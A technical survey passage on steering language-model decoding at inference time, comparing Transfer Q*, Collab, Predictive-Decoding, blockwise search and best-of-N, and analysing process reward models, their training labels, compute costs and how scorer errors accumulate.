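All three estimates can miss a rare success. In the two-branch tree, every ending on the left is worth 0.1, while on the right the base model reaches an ending worth 1 only 5 percent of the time. The decoder needs 59 rollouts on the right to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that ending at least once. With one rollout per branch and $\eta = 0.1$, it chooses the right branch 31 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent when it uses exact base-policy values.

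Rollouts are more useful when a better model writes them, such as one already tuned for this reward under a KL penalty. If the penalty strength was 1, the tuned model reaches the good ending 12.5 percent of the time, so the right branch's average reward is just above the left branch's 0.1. If it was 0.1, the tuned model reaches the good ending 99.9 percent of the time, and a single rollout is nearly always enough. But these averages predict the actual reward only if the tuned model also writes the actual ending, because the right branch's average reward is still 0.05 if the base model writes it.

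### Transfer Q\*: letting a tuned model finish

In Transfer Q\*, Chakraborty and colleagues use the many public models already tuned on preferences, often with DPO. They call such a model the baseline model, written here as $\pi_{\text{BL}}$.

In the direct version, the baseline model was tuned for the same reward $r$ that the decoder is trying to increase. At each prefix, the decoder takes 10 likely next tokens from the baseline model, appends each one, and has the baseline model finish the response. The reward model scores the 10 finished texts. If $\hat r(z)$ is the score of the text that began with token $z$, the decoder samples the next token from

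$$\pi(z\mid x,y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{BL}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(z)/\eta\big)$$

It keeps that one token, discards the rollouts and starts again.

Apart from the noise in a single rollout, this is controlled decoding using the baseline model instead of the base model for both the token probabilities and the average reward. With accurate values, it therefore does at least as well on average as the baseline model. Like controlled decoding, it values each token as if no steering would follow, but this matters less here because the baseline model already tends to produce good endings. The baseline model's values approach the $Q^*$ of the method's name only if its tuning used a weak KL penalty, and the paper's bound on the loss also depends on that penalty.

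The indirect version is for a baseline model tuned for some other reward $r_{\text{BL}}$. Its rollouts come from the wrong distribution, so the decoder weights each one by how much more likely a model tuned for $r$ would be to write it. If both models solve the KL-penalized problem exactly with the same penalty strength $\eta_{\text{tune}}$, the base model's probability cancels from the ratio:

$$\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{BL}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{Z_{\text{BL}}(x)}{Z_r(x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\text{BL}}(x,y)}{\eta_{\text{tune}}}\right)$$

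Here $Z_{\text{BL}}$ and $Z_r$ are normalizing constants. $r_{\text{BL}}$ doesn't have to be specified in advance, because the ratio of the baseline model's probabilities to the base model's determines it up to a constant. But the decoder needs this ratio for the continuation alone, given the prefix and the candidate token, and the normalizing constant then differs from one candidate to the next. Estimating that constant would require averaging over many rollouts, but the published algorithm draws one per candidate.

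### Did the tuned model or the rollouts help?

Chakraborty and colleagues tested direct transfer in six setups, mostly with models of about 7 billion parameters, and reported average rewards up to 1.45 times those of controlled decoding. In three of the setups, GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts. It rated Transfer Q\* at least as good as controlled decoding 65.34 to 67.34 percent of the time, and worse about a third of the time.

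The figure of 1.45 is hard to interpret. The paper's graphs rescale rewards so that the base model scores 0 and Transfer Q\* scores 1. If the ratio uses this scale, controlled decoding achieved about 69 percent of Transfer Q\*'s improvement over the base model. If it uses raw rewards, the ratio depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point.

The two methods also started from different models. Transfer Q\* took its candidates and rollouts from the DPO-tuned model, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe controlled decoding as relying on the values of the untuned one. The tuning alone could explain much of the difference in results. Chakraborty and colleagues also had no code for controlled decoding, so they approximated it without the trained adapter.

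Two other comparisons are fairer because they use the same tuned model throughout. GPT-4 rated Transfer Q\* at least as good as the DPO-tuned model alone 70.00 to 77.34 percent of the time, and at least as good as ARGS applied to that model 68.00 to 74.00 percent of the time. The rollouts therefore probably improved the responses beyond what tuning achieved. But they also required far more computation, and the paper doesn't report how much. Its opening figure labels best-of-N the "Oracle" and shows Transfer Q\* narrowing the gap to it, although best-of-N usually requires much less computation.

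To test indirect transfer, Chakraborty and colleagues created mismatched rewards by altering the last layer of a reward model, and also tried pairs of separately built reward models. The indirect version earned the highest average reward in every case. The direct version, which ignores the mismatch, performed poorly in the tests with altered reward models.

### Switching between tuned models

Sometimes several tuned models each partly suit the target reward, but none suits it fully. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) lets the decoder switch between such models at every token. Each model proposes 10 candidates for the next token. For each candidate, the decoder estimates the target reward the response would earn if the proposing model wrote the rest, then subtracts a penalty for that model's divergence from a reference model. The decoder adds the highest-scoring candidate to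 the text, and all the models continue from there.

Each estimate is calculated as if one model will finish the response, but the decoder can switch models again at the next token. This makes the estimates too low, but still safe to use. If they were otherwise exact, with no penalty and every token a candidate, the highest value among the models would never fall from one token to the next. The final reward would therefore be at least the average reward of the best single model for that prompt.

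Collab earned up to 1.56 times the average reward of decoding with a single tuned model, again on a rescaled axis. In the headline GPT-4 evaluation, Collab did at least as well as single-model decoding 71.89 percent of the time, but the rate fell as low as 55.10 percent in other setups. Against best-of-N sampling from the individual models, the rate ranged from 50.00 to 73.75 percent. Ties counted for Collab, so at 50.00 percent best-of-N won at least as many comparisons as it lost. Collab performed poorly when it switched between two similar models, and its average reward rose as the researchers added more diverse models.

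### Looking a few steps ahead

In *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) save computation by choosing a whole step at a time and stopping each rollout after a few more steps. A step might be one action in a simulated household, such as "go to the shelf". Their method, Predictive-Decoding, borrows from model predictive control, an engineering technique in which a controller plans several moves, makes only the first, and then plans again.

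At each point, the language model generates 8 rollouts of up to 6 steps. The decoder exponentiates each rollout's score, samples one rollout with probability proportional to the result, and keeps only its first step. By default, the score is the probability the language model assigns to the rollout, but a reward can replace it.

If the rollouts ran to the end and the score were $r/\eta$, this procedure would approach the exact rule as the number of rollouts grew, because drawing a finished response in proportion to $\exp(r/\eta)$ and keeping its first step gives that step the same probability it has under $\pi^*$. The algorithm exponentiates each score separately, as the soft value requires, but the formula in the paper averages the scores before exponentiating, as base-policy guidance does.

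The table shows how the accuracy of Llama-3 8B changed with rollout length on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It gives computation relative to ordinary decoding.

| Steps ahead | Computation | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 1 | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 77.0 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 76.4 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 14.4 | 77.9 | 52.4 |
| 6 | 21.5 | 78.5 | 57.3 |

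On GSM8K, most of the improvement came from looking one step ahead. On HumanEval, looking one step ahead barely helped, but each extension of the lookahead improved results, which makes sense if a poor choice early in a program shows up only several lines later.

The number of rollouts had a less regular effect. On HumanEval, accuracy was 51.2 percent with 2 rollouts, 54.3 with 4, 50.6 with 6 and 57.3 with 8. Because HumanEval has so few problems, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. The results also depend on reusing earlier rollouts that overlap with the current ones. Without that reuse, accuracy with 8 rollouts was 49.4 percent.

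The largest gain was on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Llama-3.1 70B completed 19.4 percent of them without Predictive-Decoding and 44.0 percent with it, but Predictive-Decoding used about 52 times the computation.

### From tokens to blocks to whole responses

A decoder can also lengthen its horizon by choosing between larger blocks of text, because a score at the end of a block reflects every token in it. In blockwise controlled decoding, the base model generates $K$ candidate blocks of $M$ tokens each, and the decoder keeps the one with the highest prefix score. It repeats this until it selects a block that ends the response. When the block is the whole response, this becomes best-of-N, and the decoder can use the reward model instead of a prefix scorer.

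Best-of-N moves only a limited distance from the base model. Its KL divergence is at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 2.93 for $N = 50$. To raise a large $N$'s bound by one, the decoder has to generate about 2.7 times as many responses. In blockwise decoding, every block contributes up to $\log K - (K-1)/K$, so the divergence builds up along the response.

The reward also accumulates across blocks. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded long responses, blockwise decoding with $K = 6$ matched best-of-50 on length and divergence. The two methods' bounds on divergence are equal after about three blocks. Choosing one of six blocks three times allows 216 combinations, but the base model generates only as much text as six responses. A user can also start reading as soon as the decoder accepts the first block, whereas best-of-$N$ can't show anything until all $N$ responses are finished.

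In helpful and harmless dialogue, choosing blocks helped much more than choosing tokens, but best-of-N gave the most reward for a given divergence. Best-of-N also did better than blockwise decoding on summaries. In dialogue, longer blocks gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence, up to 32 tokens, the longest size tested.

No method can beat the exact token-level rule at a given divergence, so choosing among larger units can outperform a token-level decoder only because the decoder falls short of that rule. Mudgal and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that best-of-N comes close to the optimal trade-off. This explains why best-of-N does well, but not why token-level steering does poorly.

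Part of that weakness comes from using base-policy values where the exact rule needs soft values, but scorer errors probably matter more. Two candidate tokens usually have similar values, so a small error can reverse their order. The values of two blocks can differ more. If the changes in value from token to token were independent, the differences between 32-token blocks would be about 5.7 times as large as those between single tokens, while the scorer's error would stay much the same. Best-of-N doesn't use the prefix scorer, and in dialogue the scorers were less accurate than the reward model.

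The length experiment supports this explanation. The scorer trained with Monte Carlo made noisier predictions than the one trained with temporal differences, and its blockwise results were clearly worse. The way divergence was measured doesn't explain the advantage of larger units, since Mudgal and colleagues used upper bounds on divergence for blockwise decoding and best-of-N, which can only make those methods look worse.

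When token scores are exact, choosing one token at a time takes fewer samples than choosing among longer continuations. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a reward that is the average of independent scores for each symbol. To raise this average by a fixed amount $\epsilon$, the number of samples that best-of-N needs over blocks of $m$ symbols grows exponentially with $m\epsilon^2$. Choosing symbol by symbol avoids this growth. If each of 100 symbols is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, keeping the better of two draws for each symbol gives an average of 0.75, while only about one in 3.5 million random complete sequences scores that high. But in this model no symbol affects the value of later ones, so there is no long-run value to estimate. Larger units are useful when the score of a short prefix is unreliable.

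A larger $N$ also gives best-of-N more chances to exploit a flaw in the reward model, which *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes as a proxy for task performance. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge methods by how often their responses win pairwise comparisons instead of by average reward. They find that best-of-N can still exploit such flaws under this measure, and they propose a variant that provably prevents this while keeping the best possible statistical performance.

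### The cost of one 500-token response

Suppose a decoder considers 10 candidates for every token of a 500-token response and generates one full rollout for each, with every rollout also ending at token 500. At position $t$, each rollout contains $500-t$ tokens after the candidate. The total is

$$10\sum_{t=1}^{500}(500-t) = 10\times\frac{499\times 500}{2} = 1{,}247{,}500$$

With the 500 tokens it keeps, the decoder generates 1,248,000 tokens. For the same number, best-of-N could generate 2,496 complete responses.

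The table compares this with cheaper designs. It counts only generated tokens and ignores the cost of scoring.

| Design | Tokens generated | Best-of-N with the same tokens | Texts scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 5,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 candidates per 50-token block, prefix scorer | 5,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 candidates per 50-token block, each continued to the end | 27,500 | 55 | 100 |
| 10 candidates per token, rollouts of up to 32 tokens | 155,220 | 310 | 5,000 |
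| 10 candidates per token, full rollouts | 1,248,000 | 2,496 | 5,000 |

The number of tokens generated grows with the square of the response length for full rollouts, and in proportion to the length for best-of-N. The tests of Transfer Q\* allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Under the same assumptions, producing one response of that length with full rollouts would take about 21 million generated tokens.

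More hardware would only partly reduce the waiting time. The 10 rollouts at each position can run in parallel, but the decoder must finish them before moving to the next token. Decoding therefore takes about 125,000 sequential generation steps, compared with 500 for best-of-N when all the responses run in parallel. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids this delay by training a reward model that scores tokens directly, as GenARM does.

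Shorter rollouts use fewer tokens but again require scoring unfinished text. Running full rollouts only at the end of each block still allows complete responses to be scored and uses about one forty-fifth as many tokens as running them at every token, but it gives the decoder fewer points at which to change course.

### Comparisons at equal computation

Ma and colleagues report the computation used by each method, which makes their results easier to compare with simple sampling. All figures below are for Llama-3 8B. The reward-model rows use Math-Shepherd, a process reward model, and include the computation needed to run it.

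| Method | Computation (trillion operations) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 7.5 | 71.3 | 29.7 |
| Majority vote over 8 answers | 59.8 | 80.9 | 31.8 |
| Predictive-Decoding | 161.3 | 78.5 | 34.0 |
| Beam search | 478.6 | 78.4 | 34.4 |
| Picking the best response by reward | 44.9 | 85.9 | – |
| Predictive-Decoding with reward | 185.2 | 87.9 | – |
| Monte Carlo tree search with reward | 376.2 | 85.5 | – |
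| Predictive-Decoding with reward, larger budget | 366.1 | 89.9 | – |

On GSM8K, a majority vote did better than Predictive-Decoding with little more than a third of the computation. On the harder MATH problems, Predictive-Decoding scored 2.2 points higher. With the reward model, it scored 2 points higher than best-of-N, which picks the best finished response, but used about four times the computation. Ma and colleagues then varied the computation on 189 GSM8K problems to see whether best-of-N would catch up if given more. Best-of-N leveled off, while Predictive-Decoding kept improving. With 189 problems, an accuracy near 88 percent has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so small gaps between the curves could be due to chance.

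Mudgal and colleagues also compared methods with the number of parallel candidates fixed at 4, 8 or 16. When the reward was length, blockwise decoding gave a better trade-off than best-of-N applied to a DPO-tuned model, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates. In dialogue, the two methods performed equally well when both were applied to the tuned model with four candidates.

Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison across eight open models in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*. Their method, AdaSearch, generates more candidates for early blocks than for later ones. For example, it might divide 12 candidates across four blocks as 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 each. They gave AdaSearch and best-of-N the same generation budget, equivalent to 30 full responses, and used GPT-4.1 to judge human preference.

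AdaSearch had a higher reported win rate against the unsteered model than best-of-N did in 31 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. Averaged over the eight models, its win rate was 76.9 percent on HH-RLHF and 64.4 percent on GSM8K, compared with 70.5 and 55.1 percent for best-of-N. Using more compute on early blocks worked better than an even split, and using more on later blocks worked worst. This ranking is unsurprising for harmful requests, where the first sentence often determines whether the model refuses, but it also held for arithmetic.

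The equal budget covers generated text but not scoring. AdaSearch scores every candidate block, while best-of-N scores each response once. In dialogue the reward model had only 0.3 billion parameters, so the extra scoring took little computation, but on GSM8K it had 7 billion, about as many as the models that generated the answers.

Methods that use equal computation can also diverge from the base model by different amounts. The divergence of best-of-30 is at most 2.43, whereas blockwise selection with 30 candidates can add that much at every block. AdaSearch may therefore perform better partly because it diverges further with the same number of tokens. This helps if the reward model is accurate, but it also creates more opportunities to select text that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

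## Scoring reasoning steps by correctness or by future success

A process reward model scores each step of a solution to a mathematics problem, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. A step's score can measure whether the step is correct or how likely the solution is to end with the right answer. Correctness depends only on the text so far. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the chance of success is the base-policy value of the prefix.

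### A correct dead end and a repaired mistake

Suppose a model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The table shows three possible first steps, with invented success rates.

| First step | Correct? | Chance of reaching 5,050 |
|---|---|---|
| "Add from the left: 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10." | Yes | 5% |
| "1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on each make 101, and there are 100 such pairs." | No | 40% |
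| "1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on each make 101, and there are 50 such pairs." | Yes | 98% |

The first step contains no error, but it leaves 96 additions to do. If the model gets each one right 97 percent of the time, it reaches the correct total about 5 percent of the time. The second step leads to 10,100, which is wrong, but the model may notice that it has counted every pair twice and halve the result. A search that can keep only one of these steps would keep the first if it scores steps by correctness and the second if it scores them by success rate.

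The success rate depends on the model that finishes the solution. A model with a calculator would nearly always reach the right answer from the first step. A model that never rechecked its work would almost never recover from the second, so its two labels match on mistakes and differ only on dead ends. Models that check and revise their reasoning repair more mistakes, so the labels differ more for them.

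### Labels from people and labels from completions

People labeled the training data for the first process reward models by reading solutions and marking each step, for example as good, neutral or bad. This is expensive because the labelers have to understand the mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labelers with rollouts. After each step, a language model finishes the solution eight times. The soft label is the fraction of these completions that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does.

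The soft label estimates the base-policy value of the model writing the completions. If that model succeeds with probability $p$, the hard label is 1 with probability

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

For the three steps in the table, this gives 34, 98 and almost 100 percent. The hard label therefore hardly distinguishes the mistaken step from the best one. Math-Shepherd used hard labels for convenience, so its scorer learned to predict whether any of eight attempts would succeed, which is closer to the best-case value.

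In a 2023 test, the scorer picked one of 256 finished solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. With solutions from LLaMA2-70B, its picks were correct 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 40.4 percent for an outcome reward model and 39.4 percent for a majority vote. With two other models, its lead over the outcome reward model was about 2 points. These results show that step labels can help rank finished solutions, but the test didn't use the scorer to guide search.

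The Math-Shepherd researchers rated each solution by its lowest step score. This suits correctness labels, since one uncorrected error can ruin a solution. With success rates, however, it penalizes a solution for a mistake that later steps corrected. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, got better results using only the last step's score. This would be expected of success rates, because little is left to predict by the last step.

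Snell and colleagues also trained a scorer on PRM800K, a public set of human labels for reasoning steps. It was so easy to exploit that even best-of-N selected solutions it had overrated. They suspect this happened because GPT-4 had written the labeled solutions, which differed from those of their own PaLM 2 models. Whether a step is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it, but a scorer trained on one model's solutions may misjudge another's.

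### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's score should measure the change it makes to the chance of success. They measure this change under a separate model $\mu$, called the prover. If $y_h$ is the step at position $h$ and $V^\mu$ is the chance that the prover reaches the right answer from a prefix, the score is

$$A^\mu(x,y_{<h},y_h) = V^\mu(x,y_{\le h}) - V^\mu(x,y_{<h})$$

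Reinforcement learning calls this quantity the advantage.

Setlur and colleagues use beam search to argue for scoring steps by progress, meaning the change in the chance of success. Suppose a new step lowers one prefix's chance of success from 60 to 55 percent, while a step added to another prefix raises its chance from 30 to 50 percent. Ranking by success favors the first result, even though its last step made success less likely. They argue that this fills the beam with continuations of prefixes that already looked promising and leaves little room to explore others.

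With exact values, however, a prefix with a 55 percent chance of success is still better than one with a 50 percent chance if the base model writes the rest. The base model's average future progress is zero from either prefix, so a good last step doesn't predict further progress. The argument for scoring progress therefore depends on the limits of the search, such as a beam that holds too few different approaches or a scorer that makes errors. It also applies only when the search compares continuations of different prefixes, because subtracting the same earlier value from all continuations of one prefix doesn't change their ranking.

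The choice of prover matters. A prover's success rate hardly changes from step to step if it is so weak that it almost always fails, or so strong that it almost always succeeds, even after a step that merely restates the question. Setlur and colleagues prove, for an idealized training update, that a prover helps more when its scores vary widely across the base model's steps, as long as they don't conflict too much with the base model's own success rates.

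They suggest using the base model with best-of-$K$ as the prover. If the base model succeeds with probability $p$ and a perfect judge picks among its attempts, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the prover's chances of success from two steps.

| Base model's success after each step | Gap, base model | Gap, best-of-4 | Gap, best-of-32 |
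|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 1% | 4 | 15 | 53 |
| 40% and 20% | 20 | 28 | 0 |
| 90% and 60% | 30 | 3 | 0 |

Such a prover never reverses the order of two steps that share a prefix, but it can widen the gap between them, which makes it easier for a noisy scorer to rank them correctly. The best $K$ depends on how hard the problem is for the base model. Math-Shepherd's hard label follows the same formula, so it already corresponds to a best-of-8 prover.

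In their experiments, Setlur and colleagues ranked prefixes by the base model's success rate plus a weighted advantage under the prover. With Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters fine-tuned on MATH, they report that this method was more than 8 percent more accurate than using an outcome reward model to pick among finished solutions. The paper gives the saving in computation as 1.5 to 5 times in the abstract but 5 to 10 times in the results.

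A closer comparison is with beam search guided by the base model's success rate alone, which they report was 8 times less efficient. The new score adds both a measure of progress and a different prover, so this result doesn't show which helped. Other tests suggest the prover did. For the 2B model, best-of-4 worked better as the prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32 at every beam size, and the 27B model did better with the 9B model as its prover than with itself. The method needs two predictors trained on data from rollouts, one for the base model's success and one for the prover's progress.

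### Lookahead with a scorer that already looks ahead

After rejecting the human labels, Snell and colleagues trained their scorer on rollouts, as the Math-Shepherd researchers had. They then used it to compare search methods on 500 MATH problems with PaLM 2-S*. Plain beam search scored each new step and kept the highest-scoring prefixes. Lookahead search first continued each candidate for up to $k$ more steps, always choosing the most probable token, and used the score at the end.

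Snell and colleagues counted $k$-step lookahead with $N$ beams as $N(k+1)$ generations, so a budget of 256 generations allows only 64 beams when $k=3$. At the same budget, lookahead generally did worse than the other methods, including plain beam search. They attribute this to the extra generations used for the continuations, and suggest that a stronger search also exploits more of the scorer's errors.

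Another explanation is the scorer's training target. An exact success rate already equals the average of the success rates a few steps later, so following one continuation adds no useful information. Lookahead can then help only by correcting the scorer's errors, for example because later prefixes are easier to judge. Longer rollouts did help considerably in the Predictive-Decoding tests on HumanEval, but the score there was the model's own probability, which is not an estimate of whether the program will run. Lookahead seems to help more when the score does not already estimate future success.

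Plain beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets but often fell behind at large ones. On the two easiest of five difficulty levels, its accuracy dropped as the budget grew. On the next two levels it consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest level no method made much progress. Some searches ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others in solutions only one or two steps long. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) connects such failures to best-of-N, which it treats as a beam search one step deep. Best-of-N can also do worse when $N$ grows past a critical value.

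### A step scorer from a whole-response reward model

Rollouts need a final answer that a program can check. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by starting from an ordinary reward model and a set of preference pairs. Its method, SP-PRM, trains on pairs of prefixes, as PARGS does, but filters them with a second reward model. It discards a pair if the second model scores the rejected response's prefix higher, and it gives more weight to pairs on which that model is confident.

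The filter removes many responses that start badly and end well, such as those in which the model makes a mistake and later repairs it. The resulting label combines the two horizons, since the winning prefix must come from the better full response and already look better than the other prefix. In dialogues by Llama-3.2-3B, removing the filter lowered the rate at which GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as good as the unguided model from 57 to 46 percent.

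Xie and colleagues justify training on prefixes with a condition they call score consistency, under which the better of two responses must have the higher-scoring prefix at every length. Taken literally, this is too strict. If one opening leads to both the best and the worst response and another leads to a middling one, the two openings must have equal scores. The scorer then can't rank one above the other, so the paper's proof that it leads to the best response fails.

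The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models, which scored 54.0 percent (1B) and 61.5 percent (3B) without guidance.

| Method | 1B, ordinary reward model | 1B, SP-PRM | 3B, ordinary reward model | 3B, SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, token by token | 45.5 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 61.0 |
| Beam search over chunks | 57.5 | 61.0 | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Best-of-8 | 50.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 |
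| Best-of-16 | 63.5 | 65.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |

SP-PRM improved every method, but ARGS still did slightly worse than no guidance. Best-of-8 gained at least as much as beam search, even though it scores only finished solutions. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from further training on mathematical comparisons, which would improve the scoring of whole solutions as well as prefixes. All the accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 problems and a standard error of about 3.5 points.

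### Finding mistakes with a success score

An implicit process reward model scores each step by the log-ratio between a trained model's token probabilities and a reference model's. In the original version, training makes the total over a solution predict whether the answer is right, and each step's share of the total serves as its score. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that many ways of dividing the total among the steps fit the same outcomes. The requirement that probabilities sum to one would in principle settle the division, as it does for GenARM, but a limited set of sampled solutions leaves the division poorly determined.

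Their alternative, IPVRM, trains on every prefix. It averages the log-ratio over the tokens so far,

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\eta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

and trains $\pi_\phi$ so that $\sigma(\bar v_t)$ predicts whether the finished solution will be right. The loss also pushes successful and unsuccessful prefixes apart by a fixed margin, so the result is a score and not a calibrated probability.

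The table compares the two versions on two tasks. ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can find the mistake in a written solution, and its results are F1 scores out of 100. The other columns show average accuracy when the scorer picks one of 4, 16 or 64 finished solutions.

| Base model | Locating mistakes, original | Locating mistakes, IPVRM | Picking solutions, original | Picking solutions, IPVRM |
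|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

Training on prefixes helped much more with locating mistakes than with picking solutions. Gao and colleagues trained their score on outcomes and never labeled steps as correct or incorrect, but it still improved at detecting incorrect steps. They scored each step by the log-ratio over its own tokens, which resembles Setlur and colleagues' measure of progress. A mistake usually lowers the chance of success, but so does a correct step toward a dead end, which the score would wrongly flag as a mistake.

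For the two smallest models, Gao and colleagues also varied the weight on different parts of the solution. Putting more weight on early prefixes helped locate mistakes, and putting more on late prefixes helped choose among finished solutions.

The scores were much less informative about single tokens. With Qwen3-0.6B, Gao and colleagues stopped solutions at random points, tried the five most probable next tokens and completed each branch once. Across 2,500 branches, the prefix score separated right from wrong outcomes moderately well, with an AUC of 0.64 (chance is 0.5). The change in score from adding the token had a correlation of only 0.02 with the outcome, about one standard error from zero. Even the exact change in the chance of success would correlate weakly with the outcome of a single completion, because one token rarely decides the answer. If a token typically changed that chance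 by 5 percentage points, the correlation would be about 0.1. Gao and colleagues used the score to train models and did not test it in guided decoding, but this result gives little reason to use it to guide decoding one token at a time.

### Both kinds of label in the same search

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared scorers trained on different labels within the same search procedure. Their own scorer, with 1.5 billion parameters, predicts success without dividing the reasoning into steps, which are hard to define in long reasoning. To train it, they took solutions written by four DeepSeek models, cut them off at random points, and had the smallest of the four models complete them. The text up to each token of a completion then serves as a training example, labeled with the final outcome.

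This reduces the computation needed for labels. Labeling each line of a 500-line solution with eight completions would take 4,000 completions. Wang and colleagues used four per solution, though their dataset still came to about 2.5 million completions and more than 30 billion tokens. Once trained, the scorer runs only at the end of each block of 4,096 tokens and uses less than 1 percent as much computation as generation.

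The table shows DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's average accuracy on four high-school mathematics competitions from 2024 and 2025. Every method had a budget of 256 generations. Each solution's vote is weighted in proportion to its score.

| Scorer | What the labels record | Vote only | Search, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Step correctness, judged by a language model | 39.8 | 40.2 |
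| Math-Shepherd-7B | Success of completions | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| Bradley-Terry model, 1.5B | Comparisons between responses | 40.6 | 42.3 |
| Value model, 1.5B | Success of completions | 43.2 | 45.7 |

Both scorers trained on success did better than the one trained on correctness. However, Math-Shepherd led it by only 1.4 points, and the two had different training data. The value model's larger lead may be largely due to its training on long solutions by the same family of models, whereas Math-Shepherd was trained on sequences of at most 512 tokens. The Bradley-Terry model, which learned from comparisons, is a better control because it had the same size and training dataset as the value model. The value model, which predicts success, beat it by 3.4 points.

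On competition mathematics, the evidence modestly favors future success over correctness as the label for training a scorer to guide search, provided that the scorer was trained on the kind of text it has to score. No experiment here compares scorers that differ only in which of the two labels they were trained on. The advantage of search over a plain majority vote was smaller for the largest model tested, falling from 5.9 points for a 7B model with 128 generations to 1.4 points for a 14B model with 64. With the 14B model, majority voting beat search by 7.4 points on one of the four competitions, each of which has only 30 problems.

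*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, applies Value-Guided Search to an agent that answers questions by searching document collections. A 4-billion-parameter value model chooses between two candidates at every step, where a step may be a search query, a summary or a final answer. Its training loss counts only the tokens the agent wrote, not the retrieved documents.

The Databricks researchers found that the benefit of this search depended on the task. A simpler method, in which the agent answers several times in parallel and then combines its answers, helped on all six tasks and needed no value model. On questions about internal company notes, the combined answer was better than all five of the originals 23.7 percent of the time, which picking one of the five could not have achieved.

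## How errors in prefix values accumulate

Even a scorer trained on the right target makes errors, and the decoder uses its scores at every token. Errors too small to matter in one choice can have a large effect over 500 choices. The size of the effect depends on whether the errors cancel out or are mostly in the same direction.

### The worst case and the typical case

Let $W(x,y_{\le t}) = \exp(V_\eta(x,y_{\le t})/\eta)$ be the exponentiated soft value of a prefix, and let $\hat W$ be an estimate that is never off by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ in either direction. The exact rule multiplies a token's base-model probability by $W(x,y_{\le t})/W(x,y_{<t})$. A decoder that has only the estimates uses

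$$\hat\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\frac{\hat W(x,y_{\le t})}{\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})\,\hat W(x,y_{<t},z)}$$

The numerator of the fraction is off by at most a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. The denominator is an average of estimates, each off by at most the same factor, and with exact values it would equal $W(x,y_{<t})$. It is therefore also off by at most $1+\varepsilon$. Each token's probability is then within a factor of $(1+\varepsilon)^2$ of the correct one, and the probability of a response with $T$ tokens is within a factor of

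$$(1+\varepsilon)^{2T}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 500$, this is about 21,000.

A 1 percent error in $W$ is an error of only $0.01\eta$ in the soft value. At $\eta = 0.1$, that is 0.001 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, and any trained scorer probably has a much larger error. The same error in the soft value causes a larger relative error in $W$ as $\eta$ shrinks, so stronger steering needs more accurate scores.

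A response reaches the worst case only if, at every position, the scorer overrates the chosen token and underrates nearly all the alternatives. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel. Errors of 1 percent over 500 tokens then add up to about $0.01\times\sqrt{500} \approx 0.22$ on a log scale, a factor of 1.25. Many positions contribute even less because the base model is nearly certain of the next token, so that token's score dominates both the numerator and the denominator, and its error cancels.

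Errors also cancel if the estimates satisfy the consistency condition. Each denominator then equals the estimate for the prefix already written, so only the first and last estimates remain, and the probability of the whole response is off by a factor of at most $(1+\varepsilon)^2$, whatever its length. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) suggests that this is why values derived from a model's own probabilities seem to guide decoding better than values from a separately trained network. Training a network by regression does not ensure that its estimates are consistent.

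### Small errors that do not cancel

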